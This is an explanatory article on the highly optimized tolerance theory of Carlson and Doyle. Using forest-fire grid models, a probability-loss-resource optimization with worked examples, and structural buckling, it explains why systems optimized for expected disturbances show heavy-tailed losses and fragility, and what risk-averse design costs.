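# Highly optimized tolerance: why systems tuned for expected disturbances fail badly under unexpected ones

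## What is highly optimized tolerance?

Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) is a theory of why systems that work very well under the conditions their designers expected also suffer rare, very large failures, and why unexpected conditions can damage them badly. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle proposed it in the late 1990s. They had power grids, computer networks and living organisms in mind, but used a forest as their example to explain the idea. The name also refers to the state of such a system, in which limited protective resources are placed where they do the most good on average, given what the designer expects to go wrong.

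### The planted forest

A forester plants trees for timber. Occasionally a spark lands on a tree, and fire spreads to every tree connected to it. The forester can stop fires by leaving strips of land bare as firebreaks, but a bare strip grows no timber. So she has to limit her firebreaks, and it makes sense to put most of them where sparks usually land, such as along a road. These firebreaks divide that part of the forest into many small stands. Far from the road she leaves large unbroken stands, because a firebreak there would take up as much land as one near the road but would rarely stop a fire.

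A spark is a *disturbance*, an event from inside or outside a system that can cause loss. Other examples are a line fault on a power grid and a surge of patients at a hospital. The forester's belief that sparks land mostly near the road is her *disturbance model*, her assumption about which disturbances occur and how often. An insurer's table of how often floods reach each street in a town is also a disturbance model.

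Suppose the land is a narrow strip with room for 100 trees, a firebreak takes up the room of 10, and one spark lands among the trees each season. With no firebreak, the forester plants 100 trees and loses them all. With a firebreak in the middle, she has two stands of 45 and loses one of them each season wherever the spark lands. If she knows that four sparks in five land at the western end, she can move the firebreak west to separate a stand of 30 from a stand of 60. Her *expected loss*, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities, is now 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60, or 36 trees. Her *yield*, the possible output minus losses and the output given up for protection, is 100 − 10 − 36, or 54 trees, compared with 45 when the firebreak was in the middle. Moving the firebreak gains her nine trees a season on average, but it also increases the largest possible fire from 45 trees to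 60.

A real forest has many stands, so its fires come in many sizes, and much of the theory concerns how those sizes are distributed. Some quantities follow a bell curve, on which extreme values are very rare. The chance of landing at least two standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 44; for four it is about 1 in 32,000, and for eight, less than 1 in a thousand trillion. Adult height roughly follows a bell curve, and nobody is twice as tall as the average adult. Some people, however, have a thousand times the average wealth. A distribution like that of wealth, in which very large values are far more common than on a bell curve, has a *heavy tail*.

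A *power law* is a heavy-tailed distribution with a particularly simple form. The chance of an event of at least size *l* falls in proportion to *l* to the power of minus alpha:

P(size ≥ *l*) ∝ *l*^(−α)

City populations come close to a power law with alpha near 1, so for every ten cities of at least 100,000 people there is roughly one of at least a million. Alpha is the *tail exponent*, and the smaller it is, the more common very large events are. If fires follow a power law with an alpha of 2, fires at least ten times as large are a hundred times rarer. With an alpha of 1 they are ten times rarer, and with an alpha of one half only about three times rarer.

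### The four features

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a preprint of December 1998, Carlson and Doyle modeled the forest on a computer as a 32-by-32 grid of sites. Each site held a tree or stood empty, and a spark burned the whole connected cluster of trees that it hit. They looked for the arrangements with the highest yield, given a map of how likely a spark was at each site. They wrote that the model was at best remotely connected with forest management. They were interested in four features of the optimized forests that they thought they also recognized in many engineered and biological systems.

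The first feature Carlson and Doyle list is high performance under the uncertainty that the designer planned for. The optimized forests were densely planted, yet unburnt trees still covered more than nine tenths of the grid on average. Carlson and Doyle saw the same efficiency in computer networks, which carry heavy traffic and keep working when a router or line fails.

Systems optimized in this way are hypersensitive to design flaws and to disturbances that nobody anticipated. One tree growing in a firebreak is enough to let a fire spread into the next stand. One of their real examples was the Ariane 5 rocket, which was destroyed on its first flight. According to Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, a software fault crashed the main flight computer shortly after launch, and control passed to the backup,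 which had crashed moments before for the same reason. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4, and the rocket did not need it in that phase of the flight. A second computer protects well against a broken component but not against an error that both computers share.

The third feature is specialized structure. Random arrangement would practically never produce an optimized forest, or a highway system with its lanes, ramps and traffic laws. Carlson and Doyle also give a laboratory example, the flow of water through pipes. In a straight, smooth pipe, water can flow without turbulence up to a Reynolds number (a measure that rises with the speed of the flow) of about 100,000, whereas in rough, twisting pipes turbulence sets in below 1,000. The smooth pipe therefore carries much more water at the same pressure. It is also hypersensitive to vibration and slight roughness of the wall, which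 make little difference in a pipe where the flow is already turbulent.

The last feature is that the sizes of the failures follow a power law. Carlson and Doyle deliberately chose a thin-tailed distribution of sparks, taken from the edge of a bell curve, but the sizes of the large fires still followed a power law. The heavy tail came from the layout, which had small stands of trees where sparks were common and large stands where sparks were rare.

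Power laws drew physicists to the subject and appear in the preprint's subtitle, but Carlson and Doyle called the power law "the least consequential of the four" features, since systems without any design produce power laws too. In 2010, Alderson and Doyle argued that a power law is statistically what one should expect wherever sizes vary enormously, much as a bell curve is where they vary little, so finding one reveals nothing about the mechanism behind it. Identifying a HOT state therefore requires looking at the other features. As a rough test, the preprint suggests rearranging something small or replacing a carefully made part with a more random one. If the behavior of the whole changes radically, the system is probably HOT.

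### Where the theory came from

Carlson worked in physics at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Doyle in control and dynamical systems at the California Institute of Technology, and their work draws on both backgrounds. Physicists commonly use the grid of trees to study percolation, the way connected clusters form as sites fill up at random. The idea of a designer who protects a system against one kind of trouble and accepts a weakness elsewhere comes from engineering. Carlson and Doyle (1999) traced power laws in designed systems to tradeoffs between yield, the cost of resources and tolerance to risk in the first full paper on the theory, *Highly optimized tolerance*. They added in a shorter letter, *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), that even a small amount of design is enough to produce HOT states on the grid.

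"Design" here includes processes that have no designer. In one version of the forest model, a simple procedure adds trees one at a time, each at the site where it raises the expected yield most. Carlson and Doyle compared this procedure to evolution by natural selection, and it produced the same compact stands and the same heavy tail. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) extends the theory from a single optimizer to many self-interested players who make decisions independently. This is closer to how a region's forests or power companies develop.

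The theory challenged self-organized criticality, which Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld had put forward in 1987 and which was by then a popular explanation of power laws in nature. The standard example of self-organized criticality is a sandpile. Grains fall one by one and steepen the pile until the next grain may move nothing or may set off an avalanche of almost any size. The avalanche sizes follow a power law, and the pile reaches this critical state without anyone arranging the grains. The counterpart in the forest model is random planting at the critical density, where a connected cluster of trees first stretches across the whole grid. Compared with this random forest, Carlson and Doyle's optimized forests are denser and yield more. They show power laws over a range of densities, while the random forest does so only near the critical one. Their stands are compact cells with clear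 borders, unlike the ragged fractal clusters in the random forest. The map of sparks largely determines the layout of an optimized forest but has no effect on the distribution of fire sizes in the random one.

### Robust to what?

Carlson, Doyle and their colleagues describe such systems as *robust yet fragile*, meaning that they are insensitive to the disturbances they were designed for but highly sensitive to others or to flaws in the design. A system can be both because each term applies to a particular property and a particular set of perturbations. Alderson and Doyle call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a given set of perturbations, their term for both disturbances and faults in the system's own parts. Using the definition requires specifying the system, the property, the set of perturbations and how to measure "the same". Fragility is the opposite and requires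 the same details. Without them, calling a whole system robust or fragile can only mean that its designers handled the tradeoffs well or badly.

By this definition, the forest's yield is robust to single sparks that land where the forester expects them, but at the same time fragile to a gap in a firebreak. Alderson and Doyle also describe reliability as robustness to component failure, and efficiency as robustness to scarce resources. A system that runs on minimal resources may be unreliable, so the conflict between efficiency and safety is a trade-off between two kinds of robustness.

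Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024) adopted this definition with small changes in *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, a long review of network research. They replaced "invariant" with "insensitive", because hardly anything in practice stays exactly the same, and asked researchers to name the model of the system as well. Their example of a badly posed question is "Are bacteria robust?", which can't be answered without specifying which bacteria, what they are doing, and what they are exposed to. Such imprecision has made some ecological findings seem contradictory. One group reported that food webs withstand species loss better when their links are denser, while another found that networks of mutually beneficial species withstand it better when their links are sparser. Schwarze and colleagues point out that such findings need not conflict, since they concern different kinds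 of robustness.

### Three claims under one name

Highly optimized tolerance bundles together three claims that are easy to confuse, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

One claim is that a system optimized for average performance has heavy-tailed losses even when its disturbance model is exactly right. This requires disturbances to be uneven. If sparks are equally likely everywhere, the best layout in Carlson and Doyle's model is a set of equal cells, so all fires are the same size. The designer must also care only about the average. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) showed that giving extra weight to large losses cuts the power-law tail short. Even when only the average matters, the tail need not be a power law. The review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes that other heavy-tailed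 distributions can result, depending on what is optimized and under which constraints.

A different claim is that optimized systems do badly under *misspecification*, when the disturbances that occur differ from the disturbance model. On the strip of 100 trees, suppose that four sparks in five land in the east. The forester who moved her firebreak west now has an expected loss of 54 trees and a yield of 36, while a firebreak in the middle would still have given her 45. Neither this sensitivity nor a heavy tail implies the other. A forester who knows exactly where the next spark will land leaves that one site bare, plants all the others, and expects to lose nothing, but if the spark lands anywhere else the whole forest burns. In a randomly planted forest at the critical density, by contrast, fire sizes follow a power law, and changing the map of sparks does not change that distribution.

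The most ambitious claim about highly optimized tolerance is that the fragility cannot be avoided. *Complexity and robustness* (2002), a later paper by Carlson and Doyle, presents specialized structure and robust-yet-fragile behavior as "inevitably intertwined". A news item from the American Institute of Physics, *HIGHLY OPTIMIZED TOLERANCE*, compared the principle to the conservation of energy, in that attempts to get around it will fail. The 1998 preprint is more modest. In its forest model, the forester can protect against gaps in the firebreaks, or against several sparks at once, by accepting a lower yield. The preprint adds that engineers commonly settle for less than peak performance for this reason. The lost yield may be large or small, so this trade-off is much weaker than a conservation law. For hard limits, Alderson and Doyle rely mainly on Bode's integral formula, a theorem about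 how far feedback control can suppress disturbances. That theorem cannot explain the forest's fragility, because the firebreaks don't move in response to a spark and the forest therefore has no feedback.

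## Why does optimizing for expected disturbances produce very large failures?

An optimized design concentrates its protection on common disturbances, so rare ones do more damage when they come. In *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, Doyle and Carlson (2000) used a model simple enough to solve by hand to show how much more damage rare disturbances do and why the sizes of the failures should follow a power law.

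### The probability-loss-resource model

The model divides the disturbances that a system faces into categories, which are easiest to think of as separate hazards. For the forester, one hazard might be a spark beside the road and another a spark on a distant ridge. Hazard *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of occurring in a given period, and when it occurs it causes a loss *l*ᵢ, such as the area burned. The designer can reduce this loss by spending resources *r*ᵢ on the hazard, but has only a total of *R* to spend on all the hazards together. The problem is to find the spending that makes the expected loss *J* as small as possible:

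minimize *J* = Σ *p*ᵢ · *l*ᵢ, subject to Σ *r*ᵢ ≤ *R*

Here Σ means a sum over all the hazards. To solve the problem, the designer also needs to know how far resources reduce a loss. Doyle and Carlson assume the same rule for every hazard:

*l*ᵢ = (*c*/*d*) · (*r*ᵢ^(−*d*) − 1)

The constant *c* sets the units of loss. Subtracting 1 makes the loss zero at full protection, when *r*ᵢ reaches 1. When *r*ᵢ is small, the subtraction hardly matters, and the loss is roughly proportional to *r*ᵢ to the power of minus *d*.

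The number *d* is the dimension of whatever the hazard destroys. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle use geometry to explain why it should appear as a power. If sparks are equally likely everywhere in a square forest, evenly spaced firebreaks are best. Twice as many firebreaks in each direction halve the sides of every stand and cut its area to a quarter. Doubling the resources therefore divides the loss by 2 to the power of 2, so *d* is 2. A long document split into linked web pages has one dimension. The loss is the time a reader waits for a page to load, and twice as many cuts make each page half as long, so *d* is 1. For something that spreads through a volume and stops at walls, *d* is 3 and doubling the resources divides the loss by eight.

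Doyle and Carlson add that *d* need not be a physical dimension, since it only has to describe how losses respond to resources. Suppose links are the scarce resource on a website and every page in a section links to every other. Splitting the section into *n* pages then takes roughly *n*² links, so halving the size of each page takes four times as many links, and *d* is only one half.

The solution comes from asking what a little more protection would save. An extra unit of resources spent on hazard *i* reduces its loss at the rate *c* · *r*ᵢ^(−(*d*+1)), the steepness of the loss curve at that point. It reduces the expected loss by *p*ᵢ times as much, because the hazard occurs only with that probability. If this saving were larger for one hazard than for another, the designer could lower the expected loss by moving part of the budget to the hazard with the larger saving. At the optimum no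 such move can help, so the saving must be the same for every hazard:

*p*ᵢ · *c* · *r*ᵢ^(−(*d*+1)) = λ

Mathematicians call λ a Lagrange multiplier. It is the amount by which one more unit of total budget would lower the expected loss. Solving the equation for *r*ᵢ and making the resources add up to *R* gives

*r*ᵢ = *R* · *p*ᵢ^(1/(1+*d*)) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/(1+*d*))

The denominator is the same for all hazards, so spending on a hazard rises with its probability, but less than in proportion. Putting these resources back into the rule for losses, and leaving out the subtracted 1, gives the relation between how rare a hazard is and how much it destroys:

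*l*ᵢ ∝ *p*ᵢ^(−*d*/(1+*d*)), or equivalently *p*ᵢ ∝ *l*ᵢ^(−(1+1/*d*))

In a two-dimensional forest, a hazard 1,000 times rarer than another receives a tenth of the resources and causes 100 times the loss. It causes about 32 times the loss in one dimension and about 178 times in three. Optimization divides resources more evenly in higher dimensions, but losses respond so much more strongly to the remaining differences that the gap between losses widens. Doyle and Carlson stress that the opposite happens in models of criticality, where a higher dimension makes very large events rarer.

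### Three hazards

For example, suppose a system has a budget of 1 and faces three hazards, exactly one of which occurs in each period, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The dimension and *c* are both 1, so the loss from each hazard is 1/*r* − 1.

When *d* equals 1, resources are proportional to the square root of the probability. The three square roots are 0.949, 0.300 and 0.100, which add up to 1.349. Dividing each square root by this sum gives the shares of the budget, and these shares determine the losses.

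| Probability | Resources | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.703 | 0.42 | 0.379 |
| 0.09 | 0.222 | 3.50 | 0.315 |
| 0.01 | 0.074 | 12.49 | 0.125 |

The expected loss is the sum of the last column, 0.82. If the designer had instead given each hazard a third of the budget, every loss would have been 2, and the expected loss would also have been 2. Optimization cuts the expected loss by more than half but raises the largest loss from 2 to 12.49.

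The rarest hazard does so much damage even though the designer has not neglected it. It receives 7.4 percent of the budget but accounts for only 1 percent of the disturbances. Dividing the budget in proportion to probability would leave it with 1 percent and a loss of 99, and the expected loss would be 2.00, the same as with equal shares. The optimum lies between proportional and equal shares. Moving another 1 percent of the budget from the most common hazard to the rarest would reduce the largest loss to 10.88 but raise the expected loss slightly, from 0.819 to 0.821.

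The disturbance model in this example is exactly right, so the designer can expect an average of 900 losses of 0.42, 90 of 3.50 and 10 of 12.49 over 1,000 periods. Someone investigating one of the large losses would find little protection against that hazard, but no mistake in the design.

### How much of the power law is assumed?

Rare hazards cause the largest losses whenever every hazard obeys the same rule and each further unit of protection achieves less than the one before. A power law requires more, as a special case of the model shows. When *d* shrinks to zero, the rule for losses turns into a logarithm, and the problem becomes data compression, which Claude Shannon posed in 1948. The hazards are now the symbols of a message, and the loss from a symbol is the length of its code word. The budget limits how many code words can be short, since no code word may be the beginning of another.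 The best code allocates resources exactly in proportion to probability, so the length of each code word is proportional to the logarithm of its symbol's rarity. A symbol 1,000 times rarer than another gets a code word only about ten binary digits longer, so the lengths have no power-law tail.

*Re-inventing Willis*, a critical survey of explanations for power laws, objects more broadly that Carlson and Doyle had to postulate three other power laws to get one for the sizes of failures. It also argues that they gave no reason why the probability of a failure should fall steadily from one side of the system to the other.

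The objection is partly right. The rule that losses fall as *r*^(−*d*) is itself a power law, although the geometry of barriers gives a good reason for it. The probabilities must also cover a wide range to produce a heavy tail. If half of a forest were twice as likely to catch a spark as the other half, the best layout would have stands of two sizes, the larger only about 1.6 times the area of the smaller. For stands to differ in area by a factor of 1,000, the probabilities of a spark have to differ by a factor of more than 30,000. The number of places at each level of probability matters more than whether the probabilities fall steadily across the map, because the hazards in the probability-loss-resource model have no location.

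### A forest planted one tree at a time

Carlson and Doyle's grid forest model helps test this objection because it has no formula relating resources to losses. A firebreak in the model is a chain of empty sites, which protects a stand of trees only once it completely surrounds them.

Carlson and Doyle used a grid of 32 by 32 sites. They set the probability of a spark at each site by multiplying a number for its row by a number for its column, both taken from the falling side of a bell curve. Sparks were therefore most common in the upper left corner and quickly became rare away from it. Their formula made a spark in the opposite corner roughly 10^20 times less likely.

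The tree-by-tree procedure started with an empty grid and planted each tree where it most raised the expected yield. It never moved or removed a planted tree, so it examined only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts. As the forest filled up, the yield kept rising past the critical density (about 59 percent of the sites on a large grid), where the yield of a random forest peaks. It peaked at more than 0.9 at a much higher density, then dropped.

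At a density somewhat below the peak, many trees in the dangerous upper left corner stood alone in a checkerboard pattern, so a spark there burned at most one tree, but fire sizes still had a power-law tail. Carlson and Doyle also tried a cruder design, in which the only firebreaks were straight lines across the whole grid, and searched for the best number and position of lines. This also gave a power-law tail, as did other spark maps, including one in which the probability of a spark fell off exponentially.

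Their explanation is the same balance as in the three-hazard example. Optimization trades the size of a stand against the chance of a spark in it, and the chance of a fire of a given size is the total chance of a spark in all stands of that size.

Results from a grid this small are weak evidence for a power law by themselves, since fires can only range from 1 tree to about 1,000. Carlson and Doyle reported that the tails extend to larger grids. Newman and colleagues later ran the same tree-by-tree procedure on a 128 by 128 grid with a bell-shaped spark map and on a strip of 10,000 sites with sparks that fell off exponentially. They also found power laws, and their formula predicted the exponents.

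### The continuous forest and its different exponent

Newman and colleagues derived their formula from a forest without a grid, in which the density of sparks *p* can vary smoothly from point to point. Let *s* be the area of the stand around a given point. Small stands keep fires small but need more firebreak for the same area of forest. The border of a stand in two dimensions is proportional to the square root of its area, so the length of firebreak per unit of area is proportional to 1/√*s*. In *d* dimensions it is proportional to *s*^(−1/*d*). If the whole forest has an area of 1, the expected yield is what remains after the average fire and the firebreaks:

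*Y* = 1 − ∫ *p* · *s* − *k* · *d* · ∫ *s*^(−1/*d*)

Both integrals run over the whole forest, and *k* combines the cost of a unit of firebreak with a factor for the shape of the stands. Making the stands around a point slightly smaller lowers the average fire at the rate *p* and raises the cost of firebreaks at the rate *k* · *s*^(−(*d*+1)/*d*). The best area is the one at which these two rates are equal:

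*s* = (*k*/*p*)^(*d*/(*d*+1))

So the size of a fire is proportional to *p*^(−*d*/(*d*+1)), as in the probability-loss-resource model. But the tail exponent is 1 + 1/*d* in the continuous forest, while Doyle and Carlson give 1/*d*. In two dimensions these are 3/2 and 1/2, so fires at least ten times as large are about 32 times rarer in the continuous forest, compared with about three times rarer in Doyle and Carlson's model. Newman and colleagues found that their simulations agreed well with their formula, both on the grid and on the strip. They noted that Carlson and Doyle's simulations had given an exponent of about 1 in two dimensions, perhaps from too few data points, and that measurements of real forest fires had given about 1/2.

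The exponent of the continuous forest is easiest to understand on a long strip that starts at a road, where sparks become exponentially rarer with distance. The chance that a spark lands beyond a given point is then proportional to *p*, the density of sparks at that point. Stands get longer with distance, so this is also the chance of a fire at least as large as the stand at that point. With *d* equal to 1, the size of a stand is proportional to *p*^(−1/2). The chance of a fire of at least size *s* is therefore proportional to *s*^(−2), which is an exponent of 2, or 1 + 1/*d*. If the sparks follow a power law instead, the exponent also depends on how steep that power law is.

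In the probability-loss-resource model, the probability of a single hazard with loss *l* scales as *l*^(−(1+1/*d*)). A tail exponent instead describes the chance of any loss of at least *l*, which is the sum of the probabilities of all hazards with losses that large, so it also depends on how many such hazards there are. If the hazards are spread evenly over the range of losses, with as many between 100 and 110 as between 10 and 20, the summing lowers the exponent by one, to 1/*d*. Doyle and Carlson in effect assumed this when they compared the model with data. But if each hazard is many times rarer than the one before it, the sum is hardly larger than its first term, and the exponent stays near 1 + 1/*d*. The three hazards above are of this second kind. The chances of a loss of at least 0.42, 3.50 and 12.49 are 1, 0.10 and 0.01. If we add back to each loss the 1 that the rule for losses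 subtracts, these chances fall with an exponent of about 2.

Manning and colleagues showed that both exponents can occur in one forest. They studied a strip with exponentially rarer sparks and a fixed number of infinitely thin firebreaks, and to keep the algebra simple they slightly changed the quantity to minimize, which makes no difference for the smallest and the largest fires. In the best layout, the length of each stand determines the length of the next one out:

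*l*(next) = e^*l* − 1

Lengths here are in units of the distance over which sparks become e (about 2.7) times rarer. Near the road, where firebreaks are dense, a stand of length 0.01 is followed by one of length 0.01005. Stand sizes change almost smoothly, as in the continuous forest, and the exponent is 2. Farther out, a stand of length 1 is followed by stands of about 1.7, 4.6 and 96, and the exponent approaches 1, or 1/*d*. Such a forest has too few very large stands to produce a visible power law, so Manning and colleagues pooled many strips with slightly different layouts. The pooled fires kept the exponent of 1. They suggest that records of real fires or web traffic may also combine data from many separately optimized systems.

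### What the derivations take for granted

All of these results depend on protection being scarce, and in the grid forest it is scarce only because the grid is small. A firebreak is one site wide however large the grid is. On a grid of a million sites by a million, firebreaks every 1,000 sites in both directions would take up 0.2 percent of the land, and no fire could burn more than a millionth of the forest. Manning and colleagues call this a pathology of the grid model, since it implies that good management could eliminate practically all fires while giving up almost no land. The continuous forest model avoids the problem because each unit of firebreak has a fixed cost, and the probability-loss-resource model avoids it because the budget is capped. If protecting a real system takes as small a share of its resources as protecting a large grid does, optimization gives no reason to expect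 large failures.

The derivations also assume that the cost of a failure is proportional to its size, so a fire twice as large is twice as bad. If cost rises with size in some other way, the optimum can produce a power law in costs but not in sizes. The derivations further assume risk neutrality, which means that a single loss of 100 counts the same as a hundred losses of 1. Without risk neutrality, the distribution loses its power-law tail.

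Finally, the designer must know the probability of each disturbance, and these probabilities must not depend on the design or change after it is finished. The hazards must also be independent of one another, connected only by the budget they share. Even a website can violate the condition that the probabilities not depend on the design, because splitting a document into more pages may change how often readers open each one. Doyle and Carlson extended their model to let the probabilities depend on the resources, and for a variety of such website problems the numerical solutions were qualitatively the same.

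## What are optimized systems fragile to, and can designers avoid it cheaply?

An optimized system can suffer a very large loss when a rare disturbance that the designer allowed for occurs, when known disturbances begin to occur at different rates, when the protection has a flaw, or when something happens that the disturbance model left out. People call a system fragile in all four cases, but optimization contributes to each in a different way, and some take far fewer resources to guard against than others.

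### Rare events and changed frequencies

The loss of 12.49 in the three-hazard example comes from a rare disturbance that the designer allowed for, so it can occur even when the disturbance model is right. If the most common hazard and the rarest one swap probabilities after the designer has allocated the budget, the losses are still 0.42, 3.50 and 12.49, but the largest now occurs in 90 periods out of 100. The expected loss becomes 0.01 × 0.42 + 0.09 × 3.50 + 0.90 × 12.49, or 11.56, which is 14 times the planned 0.82. A design with equal shares still has an expected loss of 2.00, since every hazard causes a loss of 2. Compared with that design, optimization lowered the expected loss by 1.18 per period while the disturbance model was right, but raises it by 9.56 after the swap.

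A complete swap is an extreme error, and smaller errors do much less harm. If the rarest hazard's probability doubles from 1 to 2 percent and the most common hazard's falls by one percentage point, the expected loss rises only to 0.94. A designer who had known the new probabilities could have lowered it to 0.92. The optimized design remains better than equal shares until the rarest hazard's probability reaches about 11 percent, 11 times what the designer assumed. Errors that large are quite possible for rare hazards, because they have occurred too few times to estimate their probabilities well. A hazard with a probability of 11 percent per period has about one chance in ten of not occurring in 20 periods, so 20 periods without it are poor evidence that its probability is 1 percent.

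Carlson and Doyle describe the same failure in a forest whose layout is optimal for sparks that land in a bell-shaped distribution. If the sparks land uniformly instead, the frequency of fires is proportional to their size instead of falling as size increases. Each spark is then equally likely to hit any tree, so a stand of 100 trees burns 100 times as often as a tree standing alone.

This proportion applies to individual stands. The overall frequency of large fires also depends on the number of stands of each size, and small stands are usually more numerous. The formulas of Newman and colleagues imply that in their continuous two-dimensional forest, tuned to a bell-shaped distribution of sparks, stands with areas between 10 and 100 units cover as much land as stands between 1 and 10. Uniform sparks therefore make fires in the two ranges equally common. Under the sparks the forester planned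 for, fires in the larger range were about 32 times rarer than fires in the smaller range.

### Flaws in the protection

A gap in a firebreak can greatly increase losses. Suppose that over 100 seasons, a stand of 10 trees catches 30 sparks and the stand of 100 trees next to it catches 10. Together they lose an average of 13 trees a season. If one tree grows in the firebreak between them, they become a single stand of 111 trees that any of the 40 sparks can burn, and the average loss rises to 44. Nearly all of the increase comes from the more common sparks in the small stand, which did little damage until they could reach the large one. Carlson and Doyle note that small changes to a random forest, by contrast, do not alter the distribution of fires.

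Structural engineers knew of a similar problem decades before Carlson and Doyle. A slender column under a growing load stays straight until the load reaches a critical value, then suddenly bends sideways, or buckles. If the column is a lattice of steel bars, it can buckle as a whole, or single bars can buckle between their joints. To carry a given load with as little steel as possible, an engineer thins out whatever is stronger than necessary until both kinds of buckling occur at the same load.

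Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, call it well known that optimizing structures against buckling can make them severely sensitive to imperfections, and cite two books by J. M. T. Thompson and G. W. Hunt, from 1973 and 1984. In the classic examples, a structure can buckle in two ways. If the loads that cause them are far apart, the structure can keep carrying its load after it begins to buckle. If the loads nearly coincide, the two kinds of buckling interact. When a lattice column begins to bow, for example, it presses harder on the bars along its inner side, which are already at their own limit, so the column gives way abruptly. Browne, Budd and colleagues, in *Structural Optimization via SAND and NAND*, quote Hunt's 1973 judgment that optimization leads "almost inevitably" to designs that fail in the notorious way that thin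 shells do.

Real columns are never perfectly straight, and for many structures that buckle abruptly the effect of a small imperfection follows a law that goes back to W. T. Koiter's thesis of 1945:

largest load = *P* · (1 − *S* · *θ*^(2/3))

*P* is the load at which a perfect structure would buckle, *θ* is the size of the imperfection, such as the angle at which a column leans, and *S* measures how sensitive the structure is to imperfections. Because the power is less than 1, even tiny imperfections matter. Reducing the imperfection to an eighth of its size only reduces the lost capacity to a quarter. A lattice dome in Bucharest collapsed at an estimated 40 percent of the theoretical load for a perfect dome.

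Kouhia and colleagues studied a simple column, a rigid bar on a spring. The cheapest design buckled at exactly the load that would also crush its material. The more slender this column was, the more capacity it lost to imperfections. When they minimized sensitivity to imperfections along with cost, the best design was a thick column of weak material.

Structural optimization by computer has the same problem. According to *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* (Ferrari and Sigmund, 2025), designs optimized for maximum stiffness or minimum stress often have slender bars that tend to reach their critical loads together. Requiring a higher buckling load does not reliably help, because it does not control how the structure behaves once it starts to buckle or how sensitive it is to imperfections.

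It is also hard to judge a flaw's harm from its size. *The Origin of Imperfection Sensitivity in the Buckling of Cylindrical Shells* (2026) examines dents about as deep as the wall of a thin cylinder is thick. A slight change in a dent's shape can change which instability triggers the collapse, and the critical load then changes abruptly. Nor does the critical load always fall as the dent grows. An inspector who accepts all dents below a certain size may therefore pass some dangerous ones.

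The column faces a single known load rather than a distribution of disturbances, and no power law is involved. It is sensitive to flaws because the engineer removed strength that seemed unnecessary but had kept one kind of buckling from setting off the other. The evidence from buckling therefore supports the claim that optimized systems are sensitive to flaws, but it doesn't show whether their losses have heavy tails.

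### Disturbances that the model left out

Designers allocate no resources to a hazard missing from their disturbance model, whether they optimize the budget or split it equally among the hazards they know about. Ignorance of the hazard is enough to explain this weakness. Optimization makes it worse only when it takes resources away from protection that works against many hazards at once.

*Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* gives an example from biology, the decline of the immune system with age. It uses a model related to the probability-loss-resource model, in which immune cells act more like a sprinkler system spread over all possible germs than like firebreaks. Naive cells, which have not yet encountered a germ, are the body's reserve against new infections. Over a lifetime, memory cells tuned to past infections replace many of them. The modeled body gets better at fighting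 common infections and worse at fighting rare ones, even though none of its cells wear out. In real bodies, deterioration may well add to the effect.

Protection of this general kind is hard to include in an optimization because its value depends on the probability of events that are not on the designer's list. The calculation therefore includes the protection's drawbacks but not its benefits.

### What caution costs

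Large losses under a correct disturbance model should be the easiest to avoid, because they result from what the designer chose to minimize. To show that risk aversion cuts the heavy tail short, Newman and colleagues gave their forester a utility function of a kind that economists use to describe people who dislike risk:

*u*(*s*) = (1 − *s*)^*a* / *a*

Here *s* is the share of the forest that burns, and *a* describes the forester's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral forester has an *a* of 1, and the utility is then the share of the forest that survives. When *a* is lower, each additional tree lost matters more than the one before. With an *a* of −3, a fire that burns nine tenths of the forest counts about 143 times as heavily as a fire that burns half, compared with 1.8 times for a risk-neutral forester. For any *a* below 0, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad.

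Maximizing the average utility for a given amount of firebreak adds one factor to the earlier rule for the size of a stand:

*p* · *s*^((*d*+1)/*d*) · (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1) = constant

As before, *p* is the density of sparks and *d* the dimension. When *a* is 1, the new factor is 1 and drops out. When *a* is lower, the factor stays close to 1 for small stands but grows without limit as a stand approaches the size of the whole forest, so large stands have to shrink to keep the product constant. For example, suppose a risk-neutral forester would leave a stand covering half of the forest where sparks are rare. With the same cost of firebreaks and an *a* of −3, the best stand would cover only about a quarter of the forest. The same change in *a* would shrink a stand covering 1 percent of the forest by less than 3 percent of its own area.

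The distribution of fire sizes therefore follows the old power law for smaller fires, then falls below it for larger ones. With an *a* of −5, the power law covers only about a fifth of the range of sizes. Newman and colleagues called this kind of design "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD. They found that the utilities of the fires still have a power-law tail, because a cautious forester has far fewer very large fires but minds each one much more.

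On a grid of 128 by 128 sites with a bell-shaped distribution of sparks, this caution lowered the average yield only slightly. The yield was 0.904 for the risk-neutral forest, 0.900 with an *a* of −3, and 0.888 with an *a* of −5. On 16,384 sites, the two cautious designs lost about 66 and 262 trees relative to the risk-neutral one, but no fire could destroy the entire forest.

The increase in average loss is small partly because, near an optimum, moving a little protection from one place to another barely changes the average. Moving a lot raises it more. The three-hazard example shows how quickly the expected loss rises if the designer limits the largest loss and then minimizes the expected loss within that limit. This is a cruder form of caution than a utility function, but it is easier to calculate.

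| Limit on the largest loss | Expected loss as planned | Expected loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| None (largest is 12.49) | 0.82 | 11.56 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 3.97 |
| 2 (equal shares) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Halving the largest loss raises the expected loss by only about 9 percent, but lowering the limit from 4 to 2 doubles the expected loss. Newman and colleagues warned that caution could have greater drawbacks in Doyle and Carlson's models, which include this example, and in a continuous forest where firebreaks require many resources. Their own figures come from the grid forest, where protection requires unusually few resources.

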